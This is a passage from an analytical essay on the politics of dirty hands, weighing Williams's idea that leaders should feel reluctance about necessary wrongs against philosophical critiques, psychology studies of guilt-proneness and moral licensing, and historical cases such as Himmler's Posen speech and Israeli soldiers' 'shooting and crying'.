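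This is a serious problem for Walzer, who wants leaders to feel guilty. It is less serious for Williams, because a minister can be uneasy about a lie and still think clearly about it, and the unease may make her think. But suffering is partly a stronger form of unease, and people can't choose how strongly they react. A minister who cannot sleep after breaking any promise may be a worse leader than one who is merely uneasy. Making amends may help the sleepless minister. If she explains herself to her colleague and finds him a decent post, she can feel better without deciding that she never wronged him.

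Tillyris adds that politicians who suffer may leave. He quotes Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying that he felt torn between living as a faithful Christian and leading a political party. Farron was describing a conflict between his faith and his job rather than a particular lie or betrayal, so this isn't quite a case of dirty hands. But the general worry is reasonable, and even a modest difference in how often people leave would add up. Suppose a parliament starts with 50 reluctant members and 50 untroubled ones, and that 10% of the reluctant and 5% of the untroubled leave each year. If nobody replaces them, about 17 reluctant members and 30 untroubled ones remain after ten years, so the reluctant share falls from a half to a little over a third.

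That would be a reason to make politics more bearable for reluctant people, but it would not show that the untroubled members who stayed were better at refusing unnecessary wrongs. Williams doesn't encourage quick resignations either. He says it would be an elementary misunderstanding to treat resigning like saying "I disagree" in a private conversation, because a politician has a continuing commitment to political activity.

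### Virtue without inner struggle

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes virtue from self-control. A self-controlled person wants a third glass of wine and makes himself refuse it, while a temperate person doesn't want it. Aristotle thinks the temperate person is better, because his desires agree with his judgment. This suggests that if a minister is right to break a promise but has to force herself to do it, she is only self-controlled. A fully virtuous minister would see that breaking the promise was necessary and do it without a struggle.

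The philosopher Philippa Foot offers a way to answer this in the title essay of *Virtues and Vices* (1978). She says that whether someone who finds it hard to act well shows more virtue or less depends on where the difficulty comes from. If a man finds it hard not to steal because he is the sort of person who is tempted by other people's money, he isn't thoroughly honest. If he finds it hard because he is poor, the difficulty comes from his circumstances, and he shows more virtue by not stealing.

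Foot was writing about people who find it hard to do what virtue asks, whereas the minister finds it hard to wrong someone, but we can ask the same question about her. Suppose her colleague had released her from her promise before the small party asked for the job. If she would then have appointed the other man without hesitating, her difficulty came from her circumstances: she owed her colleague the post and needed to give it to someone else. She responded to those circumstances because she is honest, so the difficulty reflects well on her. If she would still have dreaded telling her colleague because she hates awkward conversations, some of the difficulty came from timidity, and Aristotle would be right to call that a flaw.

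The political theorist William Galston makes a similar distinction in Aristotle's own terms. He thinks politicians need "toughness", which, as Nick and de Wijze explain, he places between squeamishness and innocence on one side and callousness and cynicism on the other. A politician who feels nothing about betraying a colleague is therefore too callous to be tough in Galston's sense.

Aristotle also allows that virtuous people can find it painful to act well. He says that a brave man finds wounds and death painful, and that death pains him more the better his life is, because he has more to lose. He stands his ground anyway. By analogy, a virtuous minister could feel disquiet about breaking her promise without being torn about whether to break it.

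Williams also wants leaders to hesitate before acting, which Aristotle's virtuous person might not need to do. Someone with perfect practical wisdom would know at once whether an act was necessary, as Hare's archangel would, but other people need time to find out.

### Resisting claims of necessity

The political theorist Edward Hall worries instead that leaders might find the role of the troubled wrongdoer attractive. In *Seductions of Power*, Hall (2026) asks who the theory of dirty hands is for, a question he takes from one of Williams's later essays. If it is for leaders, it presents those who order a terrible act and accept the guilt as courageous public servants who "choose to ruin themselves for the rest of us." Hall calls this martyrdom and thinks it is seductive. He draws on the German sociologist Max Weber, who called vanity the mortal enemy of good political conduct, because people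 who enjoy the feeling of making history are too ready to use power.

Hall argues that responsible leaders would strongly resist being told that a grave wrong is necessary. They would know that officials have often made this claim falsely, that their own wish for glory makes them poor judges, and that public institutions exist partly to protect people from the bad judgment of individuals. His main example is Walzer's case of the captured rebel and the hidden bombs. The philosopher Henry Shue points out that such stories assume that the authorities have the right man and that torture will quickly make him tell the truth. Real officials can only suspect that they have the right man, and torture produces much false information. Hall notes that senior British politicians, including the former prime ministers Boris Johnson and Theresa May, have nevertheless invoked the ticking bomb scenario before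 a parliamentary committee.

Arithmetic supports Hall here. Suppose a leader considers 1,000 proposals for torture over a career, of which only 20 are necessary, and misjudges 10% of each kind. She will judge 18 of the necessary proposals necessary, but also 98 of the unnecessary ones. So when she is convinced that torture is necessary, she is right less than one time in six. In the earlier example, one in ten of the lies and betrayals was necessary, and the politician who was convinced that one was necessary was right half the time. The rarer the necessary cases are, the less a leader should trust her conviction that she has found one.

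Hall also quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who says that torturers usually see themselves as patriots who dirty their hands, and perhaps lose some sleep, to keep everyone else safe. If so, people can feel disquiet about torture and still carry on, and their sleepless nights may help them think well of themselves. This shows that disquiet is not much use unless it can change what a person decides to do. It doesn't refute Williams, who never says that reluctance guarantees restraint.

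Hall thinks the theory is no safer when citizens use it. They seldom have enough information to tell a justified wrong from an ordinary one, even afterwards, and if they come to expect good leaders to do terrible things, they may become less suspicious of power. The reluctance criterion carries a similar risk, since it is advice for people who choose leaders. Voters might reason that a president so reluctant to do wrong would not have ordered torture unless it was necessary. The criterion doesn't support that conclusion, because reluctant people can still commit unnecessary wrongs.

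Hall includes Williams among the theorists he criticises, and says that responsible leaders will doubt the case for the act as well as being reluctant to commit it. But on the whole his argument extends Williams's. Williams wants a habit that makes politicians less willing to accept a wrong, and Hall wants them to be "dispositionally averse" to advice that they must commit one. A leader with Williams's reluctance is troubled by what she would do to the prisoner. Hall would also have her ask why her advisers think the act is necessary and how they could know. The two writers might disagree about how often a leader should agree to a wrong, but Hall limits his argument to serious violence and leaves open whether it applies to the grubbier acts that are Williams's main subject.

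A calm person could meet much of Hall's standard. She might refuse nearly every request for torture because she knew how rarely it could be necessary, and she might be safer than a troubled leader who trusted his advisers. She would find it harder to treat lies and broken promises the same way, because more of them are necessary and she couldn't refuse almost all of them. Nobody formally asks a minister to mislead a colleague, either, so she has to notice for herself, often during a conversation, that she is about to do it.

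## Do people prone to guilt or averse to harm behave better?

Psychologists do not seem to have tested the reluctance criterion directly, but they have studied guilt-proneness and aversion to harm, two traits that resemble reluctance. Guilt-proneness is a tendency to expect to feel bad about doing wrong, even if nobody finds out. Researchers usually measure it by asking about small private wrongs. For example, they ask people to imagine breaking the photocopier at work out of frustration and leaving without telling anyone, then to rate how likely they would be to feel bad about it.

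This is close to the disquiet that Williams wants politicians to feel. But his criterion is about people who mind necessary wrongs, and nothing in the story makes it necessary to walk away from the photocopier. A high score therefore shows only that someone expects to mind unnecessary wrongs.

### Honesty with small sums

*Who Is Trustworthy?* (Levine, Bitterly and colleagues, 2018) reports six studies of whether guilt-prone people honour other people's trust. Most of the studies used a trust game. In one version, the first player has a dollar and can keep it or pass it to the second player. If she passes it, it grows to $2.50, and the second player can keep it all or give half back. The researchers told participants that chance had decided their roles, but in fact gave all of them the second role. The third study used a different game. Participants knew that the amount of money in a jar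 was an even number, and they could gain by telling a partner that it was odd.

| Study | Participants | Trustworthy choice | Least guilt-prone quarter who made it | Most guilt-prone quarter who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401, online | Give back half of $2.50 | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 139, laboratory | Give back 3 of 6 lottery tickets | 35% | 54% |
| 3 | 399, online | Tell the truth about the jar | 57% | 82% |
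| 4 | About 300, laboratory and online | Give back 3 of 6 lottery tickets | 33% | 52% |

Each extra standard deviation of guilt-proneness multiplied the odds of the trustworthy choice by about 1.3 to 1.6. So if someone of average guilt-proneness has an even chance of giving the money back, someone one standard deviation above average has a roughly 57% to 62% chance. In the second and smallest study, the gap between the most and least guilt-prone quarters fell just short of statistical significance. In the third, guilt-proneness still predicted honesty after the researchers controlled for gender and the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness.

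These results fit Quinton's milder version of the criterion better than Williams's own. In the first study, over a third of the least guilt-prone people gave half the money back, and over a third of the most guilt-prone people kept it all. Saying that people who scored low had little chance of behaving well would overstate the results.

Guilt-prone people seemed to behave well because they felt responsible for their partner, not simply to avoid feeling guilty. In the fourth study, participants imagined playing the game and rated what would influence them, including how guilty they would feel about keeping the money and how responsible they felt for their partner's earnings. Later, they played for real. Felt responsibility statistically accounted for the link between guilt-proneness and giving money back, while expected guilt did not. This fits the idea that reluctance helps by making a minister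 think about the person she is about to wrong.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, though. People who felt responsible also tended to expect guilt (the two ratings had a correlation of about 0.8), so it is hard to separate their effects. One of the responsibility questions also asked people how morally obligated they felt to share the money, which is very close to asking whether they would share it.

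The fifth study varied how much the partner had risked. The partner started with $20 and passed either $2 or the whole $20, and the amount passed then tripled. Guilt-prone people gave back a larger share than others when the partner had passed everything, but not when the partner had passed $2. Levine and colleagues conclude that guilt-prone people respond to being relied on and are not more generous in general.

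This could be a problem in politics. The housing minister's colleague relies on her, but politicians also wrong many strangers who have never personally trusted them with anything. A guilt-prone minister might feel more responsible to her party than to these strangers. The experiment can't settle this, because a partner who passed only $2 still had $18 and needed no help. Levine and colleagues also define trustworthiness as meeting the other person's expectations, and they point out that those expectations may be bad. A boss may trust an employee to keep quiet about dangerous misconduct.

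In the last study, 552 people who had scored in the top or bottom third for guilt-proneness read either a code of conduct about responsibility to others or instructions to look out for themselves before playing. Among people low in guilt-proneness, 39% gave money back after reading the self-interested text and 63% after reading the code. Among the guilt-prone, the figures were 61% and 86%, so the text mattered about as much as the trait. No group read a neutral text, so the code may have improved people's behaviour, or the self-interested text may have made it worse. Either way, it seems risky to choose a minister for her conscience and then surround her with colleagues who don't take moral objections seriously.

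### Misconduct and leadership at work

Studies of employees come closer to Williams's subject, since employees have real colleagues they can wrong. In *Moral Character in the Workplace* (2014), Cohen, Panter and colleagues followed 1,020 American employees for three months and then repeated the study with another 494. Participants filled in personality questionnaires and then reported each week how often they had done any of 32 harmful things, such as being rude to clients, taking supplies home or leaving early. Coworkers of 341 participants also reported what they had seen over the previous month.

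More guilt-prone employees committed less misconduct, according to both their own reports (rank correlation −0.17) and their coworkers' reports (−0.19). Of two employees who differed in both guilt-proneness and misconduct, the more guilt-prone one would be the better behaved roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring because guilt-prone people might simply be less willing to admit to misconduct, which would not affect what their coworkers saw.

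Empathic concern had almost the same correlations as guilt-proneness, and self-control, which the researchers measured only in the second group, had stronger ones, at −0.31 and −0.26. Aristotle ranked self-control below true virtue, but an employer who only wanted fewer thefts might prefer to hire for it. These correlations count against the idea that only reluctant people are likely to restrain themselves, although the same people often have both reluctance and self-control.

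"Emotionality", a broad trait that includes worrying about little things, had almost no correlation with misconduct. Employees who said they would hide or withdraw after a public failure, for example by pretending to be sick after a boss criticised them, committed more misconduct than others. This supports the distinction between disquiet and suffering. A minister who avoids her colleague because she can't bear to face him may be just as upset as one who goes to explain herself, but she is less likely to behave well.

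Skill at moral reasoning barely correlated with misconduct either. The researchers tested it with stories such as that of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Williams might have welcomed the weak correlation, since he thought that good decisions depend on habits of feeling. But Cohen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that nobody needs much skill to see that stealing from work is wrong. They suspect that reasoning matters more in rare, difficult cases such as whistleblowing. A politician who has to judge whether a lie is necessary also faces a difficult case, so we can learn little from this study about how guilt-prone people would judge it.

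*Predicting Counterproductive Work Behavior from Guilt Proneness* (Cohen, Panter and Turan, 2013) also found less misconduct among guilt-prone employees, in a sample from many industries and levels of seniority. In further studies by the same three researchers, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Good, the Bad, and the Guilty*, guilt-prone people were less likely to lie for money or cheat in negotiations. Taya Cohen is an author of all these studies, including the trust-game studies, so the findings are less independent than their number suggests.

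Guilt-proneness need not keep someone from leading a small group. Krakovsky (2012) describes how a separate team at Stanford, Becky Schaumberg and Francis Flynn, gave personality tests to groups of four or five strangers. When the groups worked on a task without an appointed leader, the guilt-prone members did more of the leading. In another study, people who worked with young managers rated the guilt-prone ones as more capable leaders. Schaumberg thinks this is because guilt-prone people feel responsible for others, and other people notice. These findings don't show that guilt-prone leaders commit fewer wrongs, and rising to the top of a government may take other qualities.

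Guilt-prone people may also be more loyal to their organisations. Flynn and Schaumberg (2012), in *When Feeling Bad Leads to Feeling Good*, argue that proneness to guilt makes people work harder, which strengthens their attachment to the organisation. This is good for an honest employer, but politicians often commit wrongs for the sake of a party or a government, and an official who feels guilty about letting her party down has an extra motive to lie for it.

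### Accepting harm for a greater good

None of these studies measures how people react to a wrong that might be necessary. Studies of sacrificial dilemmas do, using cases in which someone can save several people by harming one, as in Williams's example of the man who can save nineteen people by shooting another. Researchers usually call accepting the harm a "utilitarian" answer.

Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Morals*, gave participants these dilemmas along with several personality questionnaires. People who accepted the harm more often scored higher for psychopathic traits and for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, and were more likely to find life meaningless. Bartels and Pizarro were criticising psychologists who treat the utilitarian answer as the correct one. If those psychologists were right, the people who made the fewest moral mistakes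 would tend to be more psychopathic and manipulative.

Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues (2015) reported four studies in *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good*. In the first, people who accepted sacrificial harm were also more lenient about clear wrongdoing in business. In the second, such people gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. The other two studies found no link between accepting sacrificial harm and thinking that people should make personal sacrifices to help distant strangers.

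The business finding comes closest to Williams's claim, because it links being comfortable with a well-justified wrong to being comfortable with unjustified ones. But participants were judging wrongs, not committing them. Williams's ideal politician would also have looked bad on this test, because she would accept the harm reluctantly and the questionnaire recorded only whether people accepted it.

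### Separating aversion to harm from concern for outcomes

Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski (2013) developed a way round part of this problem in *Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations in Moral Decision Making*. Their method, process dissociation, uses two versions of each dilemma. For example, police could torture a prisoner to find a bomb that will kill dozens of people in one version and only spray them with paint in the other. Someone who cares about outcomes should accept the torture only if the bomb is deadly, while someone who is averse to harm will tend to reject it in both versions.

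Let *U* be the probability that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer. When it doesn't, let *D* be the probability that aversion to harm decides it. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

- Probability of rejecting harm that brings no greater good = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- Probability of rejecting harm that brings a greater good = (1 − *U*)*D*

*U* is the probability of rejecting a pointless harm minus the probability of rejecting a useful one, and *D* is the second probability divided by 1 − *U*. For example, someone who rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 45% of the useful ones has a *U* of 0.45 and a *D* of about 0.82.

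If her aversion to harm falls to 0.20 while her concern for outcomes stays the same, she rejects only 11% of the useful harms instead of 45%, so she looks more decisive when harm is needed. But she also rejects only 56% of the pointless harms instead of 90%. As Williams feared, she becomes readier to do a wrong both when it is necessary and when it isn't.

The table adds two other invented people.

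| Person | *U* | *D* | Rejects useful harm | Rejects pointless harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to harm | 0.45 | 0.82 | 45% | 90% |
| Less averse to harm | 0.45 | 0.20 | 11% | 56% |
| Less averse, but very concerned about outcomes | 0.88 | 0.20 | 2% | 90% |
| Very averse and very concerned about outcomes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 11% | 99% |

The person in the third row is a problem for Williams's view. She has little aversion to harm, yet she rejects pointless harm as often as the person in the first row and hardly ever rejects useful harm. If there are many people like her, aversion to harm isn't the only protection against unnecessary wrongs. The second and fourth rows support his view, however. Both people accept useful harm 89% of the time, so an observer who saw only those decisions couldn't tell that one of them would reject nearly every pointless harm and the other only a little over half.

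Conway and Gawronski also found that doing a second mental task while answering lowered people's *U* but not their *D*, which is a reason to worry about relying on concern for outcomes alone. Encouraging people to empathise with the victim raised *D* and left *U* unchanged. Suppose that a distraction cut *U* from 0.88 to 0.45, which is probably a much larger fall than a laboratory task would cause. A person whose *D* was 0.20 would go from rejecting 90% of pointless harms to rejecting 56%, while someone whose *D* was 0.82 would go only from 98% to 90%. Ministers make many decisions when they are tired or distracted, so a habit that survives distraction would be valuable to them.

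The equations use the same *D* for both versions of a dilemma, so they assume what Williams needs to show, that aversion to harm is as strong when the harm is useful as when it is pointless. These calculations therefore illustrate Williams's claim but can't prove it. If a minister had learned to mind only pointless harms, and rejected 90% of them but none of the useful ones, the method would give her a *U* of 0.90 and a *D* of zero, and so would count her well-trained feelings as pure concern for outcomes.

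The dilemmas also tell participants what the harm will achieve, so they have nothing to gain from a second look, unlike the politician with 100 proposals. The studies therefore do not test the main way Williams thinks reluctance works.

Process dissociation does help interpret the findings about antisocial traits. Conway, Jacob Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied to Kahane and colleagues in *Sacrificial Utilitarian Judgments Do Reflect Concern for the Greater Good*. They replicated many of the earlier results when they scored the dilemmas in the usual way. When they measured *U* and *D* separately, antisocial traits went with low aversion to harm but not with high concern for outcomes. They also found that philosophers who described themselves as utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to accept the sacrifice, which suggests that some people accept it on principle.

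This is better evidence for Williams than the original studies were. It suggests that the worrying sign is a lack of aversion to the harm, not willingness to do a necessary wrong in itself. But *D* is calculated from people's answers, and it doesn't show whether someone who accepts the harm feels any disquiet about it. The finding also doesn't show that everyone with little aversion to harm has an antisocial character.

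### From small wrongs to great power

None of these studies followed people who hold great power. Their participants were mostly students, people doing paid surveys online and ordinary employees. The employees in the diary studies had a median income of $44,000, and the researchers classed them as supervisors if at least one person reported to them. Applying the findings to a head of government would be a large extrapolation, even if power had no effect on character.

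The stakes were also small. A participant in the first trust game gave up $1.25 by being honest, and in the fifth study, which used larger sums, only a quarter of the participants received the money they had chosen to keep. Small stakes could make the studies understate the importance of guilt-proneness, since some guilt-prone people may feel that keeping a stranger's dollar isn't really wrong. They could also make the studies overstate it, because guilt-prone people who resist a small temptation may still give in to a large one.

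Politicians also have better excuses than the players in these games. The housing minister can tell herself that several thousand families needed homes, but a player who keeps the whole $2.50 can hardly claim she did it for others. Guilt-prone people may be less able to resist this kind of excuse, because they feel responsible to the people who would benefit. We can't tell from the games whether this is true, because only the two players had anything to gain or lose.

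In a third survey by Cohen and colleagues, of 665 adults, guilt-proneness predicted people's stated views on right and wrong much better than the misconduct they admitted to. Its correlation with approval of dishonest negotiating tactics was −0.43, but its correlation with admitted delinquency, such as theft, vandalism and cheating in exams, was only −0.13. Part of the reason may be that the question about exams concerned high school and college, which many participants had attended decades earlier.

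A better test of Williams's criterion would be to follow officials with real authority for several years. Researchers would ask them how they felt about disagreeable acts that were plainly necessary, and independent judges would later count the unnecessary ones the officials had committed. This would be hard, because officials hide many of their wrongs and people disagree about which were necessary.

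It would also need honest answers from the officials. The employees in the diary studies answered anonymously, and Cohen and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether such questionnaires work when people are identifiable and want to make a good impression. In strategy+business' *How Your Hiring Process Could Predict Unethical Behavior*, Cohen says job applicants may be motivated to hide parts of their character, so employers need less direct ways to assess it. A candidate for high office has an even stronger motive to hide hers, and she could easily guess which answer to the photocopier question would make her look good.

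## How do people who feel reluctant still come to do terrible things?

Some people who did terrible things seem to have found them hard to do. Williams's criterion allows for this, so anyone who uses it to choose leaders needs to know how reluctance can fail to stop people from doing wrong. People can override the feeling, use it as an excuse, or stop having it.

### Overriding the feeling and being proud of it

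On 4 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, gave a secret speech to its senior officers in the occupied Polish city of Posen. He introduced the murder of the Jews by recalling June 1934, when SS men had shot their own comrades on orders. "It made everybody shudder," he says in the translation in *Heinrich Himmler’s speech at Posen* (2015), but he added that each man knew he would do it again if ordered. He said most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together. He told them that enduring this while remaining "decent" had made them hard, and he called it a page of glory that nobody would ever write. Himmler turned a feeling that could have stopped his men into a reason for pride, because in his account the harder the task was, the more credit they deserved for doing it.

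Hannah Arendt (1963), in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her account of Eichmann's trial, explains why Himmler needed to talk like this. The killers were not sadists, and the SS tried to weed out men who took physical pleasure in the work. Commanders therefore had to overcome their men's "animal pity", which normal people feel when they see physical suffering. Arendt thinks Himmler did this by turning that pity towards the self. Instead of thinking about the horrible things they had done to people, the men could think about the horrible things they had to watch and how heavily the task weighed on them. He also told them that they were part of something historic and could expect it to be hard to bear.

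Like the torturers Dorfman describes, the men could go on feeling distressed and go on killing.

Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, compares Himmler with the hero of Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape slavery, but he believes he is wronging Jim's owner, because he grew up in rural Missouri and has never questioned the principle that slaves are property. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Then Jim calls him his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two slave-hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says white, and he despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right. Bennett points out that every argument Huck can think of favours giving Jim up, and that he has only a feeling against it.

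On Bennett's account, Himmler faced the same sort of conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, but he followed the morality. He boasted that the SS had found a narrow path between becoming "heartless ruffians" and suffering nervous breakdowns. He also ordered that executions in the camps be carried out without harming the executioners' characters. His physician, Kersten, reported that Himmler described the killing as a great burden on him. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a division in his patient's mind.

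The historian Jason Dawsey is less willing to credit Himmler with sympathy. In the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* (2023), he finds that the speech shows plenty of sympathy for the SS and none for the people they murdered. Two days after that speech, Himmler told a meeting of Nazi regional leaders that the "Jewish question" was the most difficult he had faced in his life. He also told them he had decided to kill the children as well, so that they could not grow up and take revenge. Bennett relies on what Himmler said about himself and what Kersten remembered, so it is hard to know how much pity Himmler felt. Arendt's explanation requires only the weaker claim that many of his men found the killing horrible.

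A defender of Williams could reply that none of these men felt disquiet about a moral cost. By Himmler's principles, his victims had no just complaint, so even if he suffered, as Kersten claimed, he did not see that he had wronged anyone. This reply saves the criterion but makes it harder to use, because people judging a leader will usually learn that he is troubled before they learn what troubles him.

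Reluctance does little to prevent atrocities if someone else decides what counts as necessary. "We shall never be rough and heartless when it is not necessary," Himmler told his officers in *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)*. He had just said that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed from exhaustion while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether they finished the ditch. He added that any officer who objected that the digging would kill women and children was "a murderer of your own blood", because German soldiers would die without the ditch. An officer who accepted this would feel guilty about his own scruples.

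Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies, as well as the other way round. He doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. A mother may have to hand a sick, screaming child to the doctor, and Bennett thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War despite many ghastly incidents. But if a principle keeps requiring things that sicken the person who holds it, that is some evidence against the principle. Huck never tests his principles this way. He concludes that morality is too much trouble and decides to do whatever comes handiest, which works only because his sympathies are broad and kind. Bennett says principles are still worth having for when a person is angry, depressed or selfish and sympathy fails.

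Strong inner conflict isn't a reliable sign of concern for victims. Arendt describes the conspirators who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 as having endless crises of conscience, almost all about treason and their oath of loyalty rather than the murder of the Jews. She contrasts them with two peasant boys who refused to join the SS when it drafted them at the end of the war. On the day of their execution, the boys wrote to their families that they would rather die than burden their consciences with what the SS had to do. Arendt says that people like them never suffered a crisis of conscience, because they could still tell right from wrong. She may be too hard on the conspirators, since she admits that some of them may have turned against the regime after the attacks on Jews in November 1938. But the boys seem to have refused calmly, and Tillyris thinks a good politician can be similarly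 calm when acting.

### "Shooting and crying"

Himmler kept his men's distress secret from the public, but Israeli soldiers have often made theirs public. Israelis have a dismissive phrase for this, *yorim ve'bochim*, or "shooting and crying". In *From “Shooting and Crying” to “Shooting and Singing”* (Contending Modernities, 2019), Gil Hochberg, a scholar of Hebrew literature, traces the tradition to S. Yizhar's novella *Khirbet Khizeh* (1949), in which young Israeli soldiers have orders to clear Palestinian villages after the 1948 war. The narrator's conscience troubles him, but he wants to belong, so he joins in and leaves his remorse for later.

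Critics say that this kind of anguish absolves the person who feels it. Hochberg argues that over the years the stories became as much about self-justification as about remorse, and that they helped Israel to go on seeing itself as young and innocent. She quotes the novelist Amos Oz, who fought in 1967 and 1973, as saying he was sorry that he had had to do many things but had done "nothing that I am ashamed of". Oz may have been right about his own conduct, but someone who says this about everything they do can express regret without ever admitting that they wronged anyone. Hochberg finds the same logic in a remark she attributes to Golda Meir, that Israelis could forgive the Arabs for killing Israeli sons but not for making Israelis kill Arab sons. The remark casts the people who did the killing as the injured party, as in Arendt's account of the SS, though the crimes are not comparable.

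Nurith Gertz and Gal Hermoni, in a Hebrew essay on film and literature, report that critics have made a similar complaint about three Israeli films on the first Lebanon war, *Beaufort*, *Waltz with Bashir* and *Lebanon*. These critics say the films present a moral soldier who is the victim of a reality that forces him to act against his conscience. Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *'Shooting and crying'* argues that a soldier who confesses clears his conscience somewhat but does nothing to prevent abuses while they are happening or to have anyone prosecuted afterwards.

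The choice of audience may help a reluctant person carry on. Shirly Bahar and Ilana Szobel open a Hebrew study of soldiers' confessions on film with Albert Camus's observation that people often confess to those who share their weaknesses. Camus adds that such listeners offer a little pity and some encouragement to carry on, and that those who confess to them want to stop being guilty without making the effort to change.

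The other side argues that expressing anguish publicly keeps conscience alive. In the summer of 1967, a group of kibbutz members recorded conversations with veterans of the Six-Day War. Moment's *How the Six-Day War Veterans Felt* (2017) describes the resulting book, *Soldiers' Talk*, which sold five times its first print run within a year. The soldiers admitted to fear, talked about how to treat the enemy without "cheapening life", and said it felt lousy to belong to a conquering army. Many Israelis had been celebrating the victory and had not heard soldiers speak like this.

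People also apply the phrase to Breaking the Silence, a group founded in 2004 by soldiers who had served in Hebron. It has collected testimonies from more than 1,400 soldiers, and says it checks them against other witnesses or the archives of human rights organisations. Its critics accuse it of slandering the army, while its admirers think such testimony gives the army its moral foundation. Whichever side is right, a veteran who gives evidence to end a practice is doing more than clearing his conscience. His testimony comes too late for the people he wronged, but a recruit who reads it may recognise the same order when he receives it. *Khirbet Khizeh* became required reading in Israeli high schools, so generations of students learned about the expulsions from a narrator who had taken part in one.

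Hochberg thinks the tradition is over and the shooting now continues without the crying. Her example is a promotional video for the 2019 Eurovision Song Contest in Tel Aviv, in which two cheerful hosts joke about "a land of war and occupation". One video is weak evidence of a national change. But if she is right, both critics and defenders of the crying have overstated its importance. Soldiers didn't need it to carry on, and decades of it did not produce the restraint its defenders hoped for.

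### Moral licensing

Psychologists have studied a related excuse called moral licensing, in which people allow themselves a wrong because they have already shown themselves to be good. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to choose an outstanding Black candidate for a job. These participants were later more willing than others to say that a different job would suit a white person better. They seemed to feel they had proved they weren't prejudiced.

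The housing minister might treat her own unease as the same sort of proof. She could reason that a callous person wouldn't feel so bad about misleading a colleague, so she must be a decent person who lies only when she has to.

This is an extrapolation, because the experiments gave people good deeds or good qualities to look back on, not pangs of conscience. One of the best-known suggests that feeling bad about oneself can have the opposite effect. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave about $1 on average, those who used neutral words nearly $3, and those who used unflattering words over $5. These results suggest that a minister who thinks "I have wronged him" would behave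 better next time, but that she might behave worse if she thinks "how good of me to mind".

But the experiment was small, and Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and colleagues (2014) failed to reproduce its licensing effect in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who has just been reminded of her goodness would behave worse than someone who hasn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that this figure is too high. In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this using two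 methods, one of which left a small effect and the other practically none.

A later analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2023), may explain some of the inconsistency. It found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations when somebody had watched the participants behave well, and of less than 0.15 when nobody had. If that holds up, people rely more on a good reputation with others than on a good opinion of themselves to excuse later wrongs. A minister's unease would then do little to license her next lie if she had kept it private. It might do more if she had described it to an admiring interviewer, although nobody seems to have tested this.

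### When the discomfort wears off

Williams's politician has to keep her reluctance through a long career of doing things she dislikes. János Kis, a Hungarian philosopher and former dissident who led a liberal party after the fall of communism, doubts that many politicians can. Tillyris quotes him as saying that they are in danger of "progressively losing the capacity to perceive the moral awkwardness" of their dirty acts. Tillyris adds that politicians who no longer see what is bad about necessary wrongs may also stop distinguishing them from ordinary sleaze. This would be a problem for the criterion, because the job would destroy the reluctance that made someone fit for it.

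Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) showed participants clear pictures of a jar of pennies and asked them to advise a partner, who had a poorer view, on how much money it held. In some rounds, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high. Their exaggerations grew over the experiment when they themselves stood to gain, whether the partner gained or lost, but not when only the partner benefited. The researchers also scanned some participants' brains and found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to their lies. The larger the drop from one lie to the next, the more dishonest the next lie tended to be.

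This fits the idea that an unpleasant feeling holds people back until repetition dulls it. But the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, including novelty, and the researchers scanned only 25 people. Participants may also have learned that nobody was going to punish them, which would make them bolder even if their feelings stayed the same. Self-interest seems to have made the lies grow, and politicians' lies are usually at least partly self-interested. The housing minister's first lie, for example, helped her own career as well as her bill.

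People can also argue themselves out of discomfort. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) surveyed staff at prisons in three southern American states that carry out the death penalty. They asked about ways people detach an act from their own moral standards, such as denying responsibility or seeing the victim as less than human. Members of the execution teams did this most, staff who comforted prisoners and the families did it least, and guards who had no part in executions fell in between. Execution team members were also the most likely to offer moral, social and economic justifications for executions.

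The survey can't show that carrying out executions changed anyone's mind, since people who already held these views may have been readier to join the teams. It also doesn't settle whether executions are wrong. But if the work did change people's minds, the change would be hard to reverse. Someone who has lost her unease through mere repetition might recover it after a rest, while someone who has acquired justifications would still have them.

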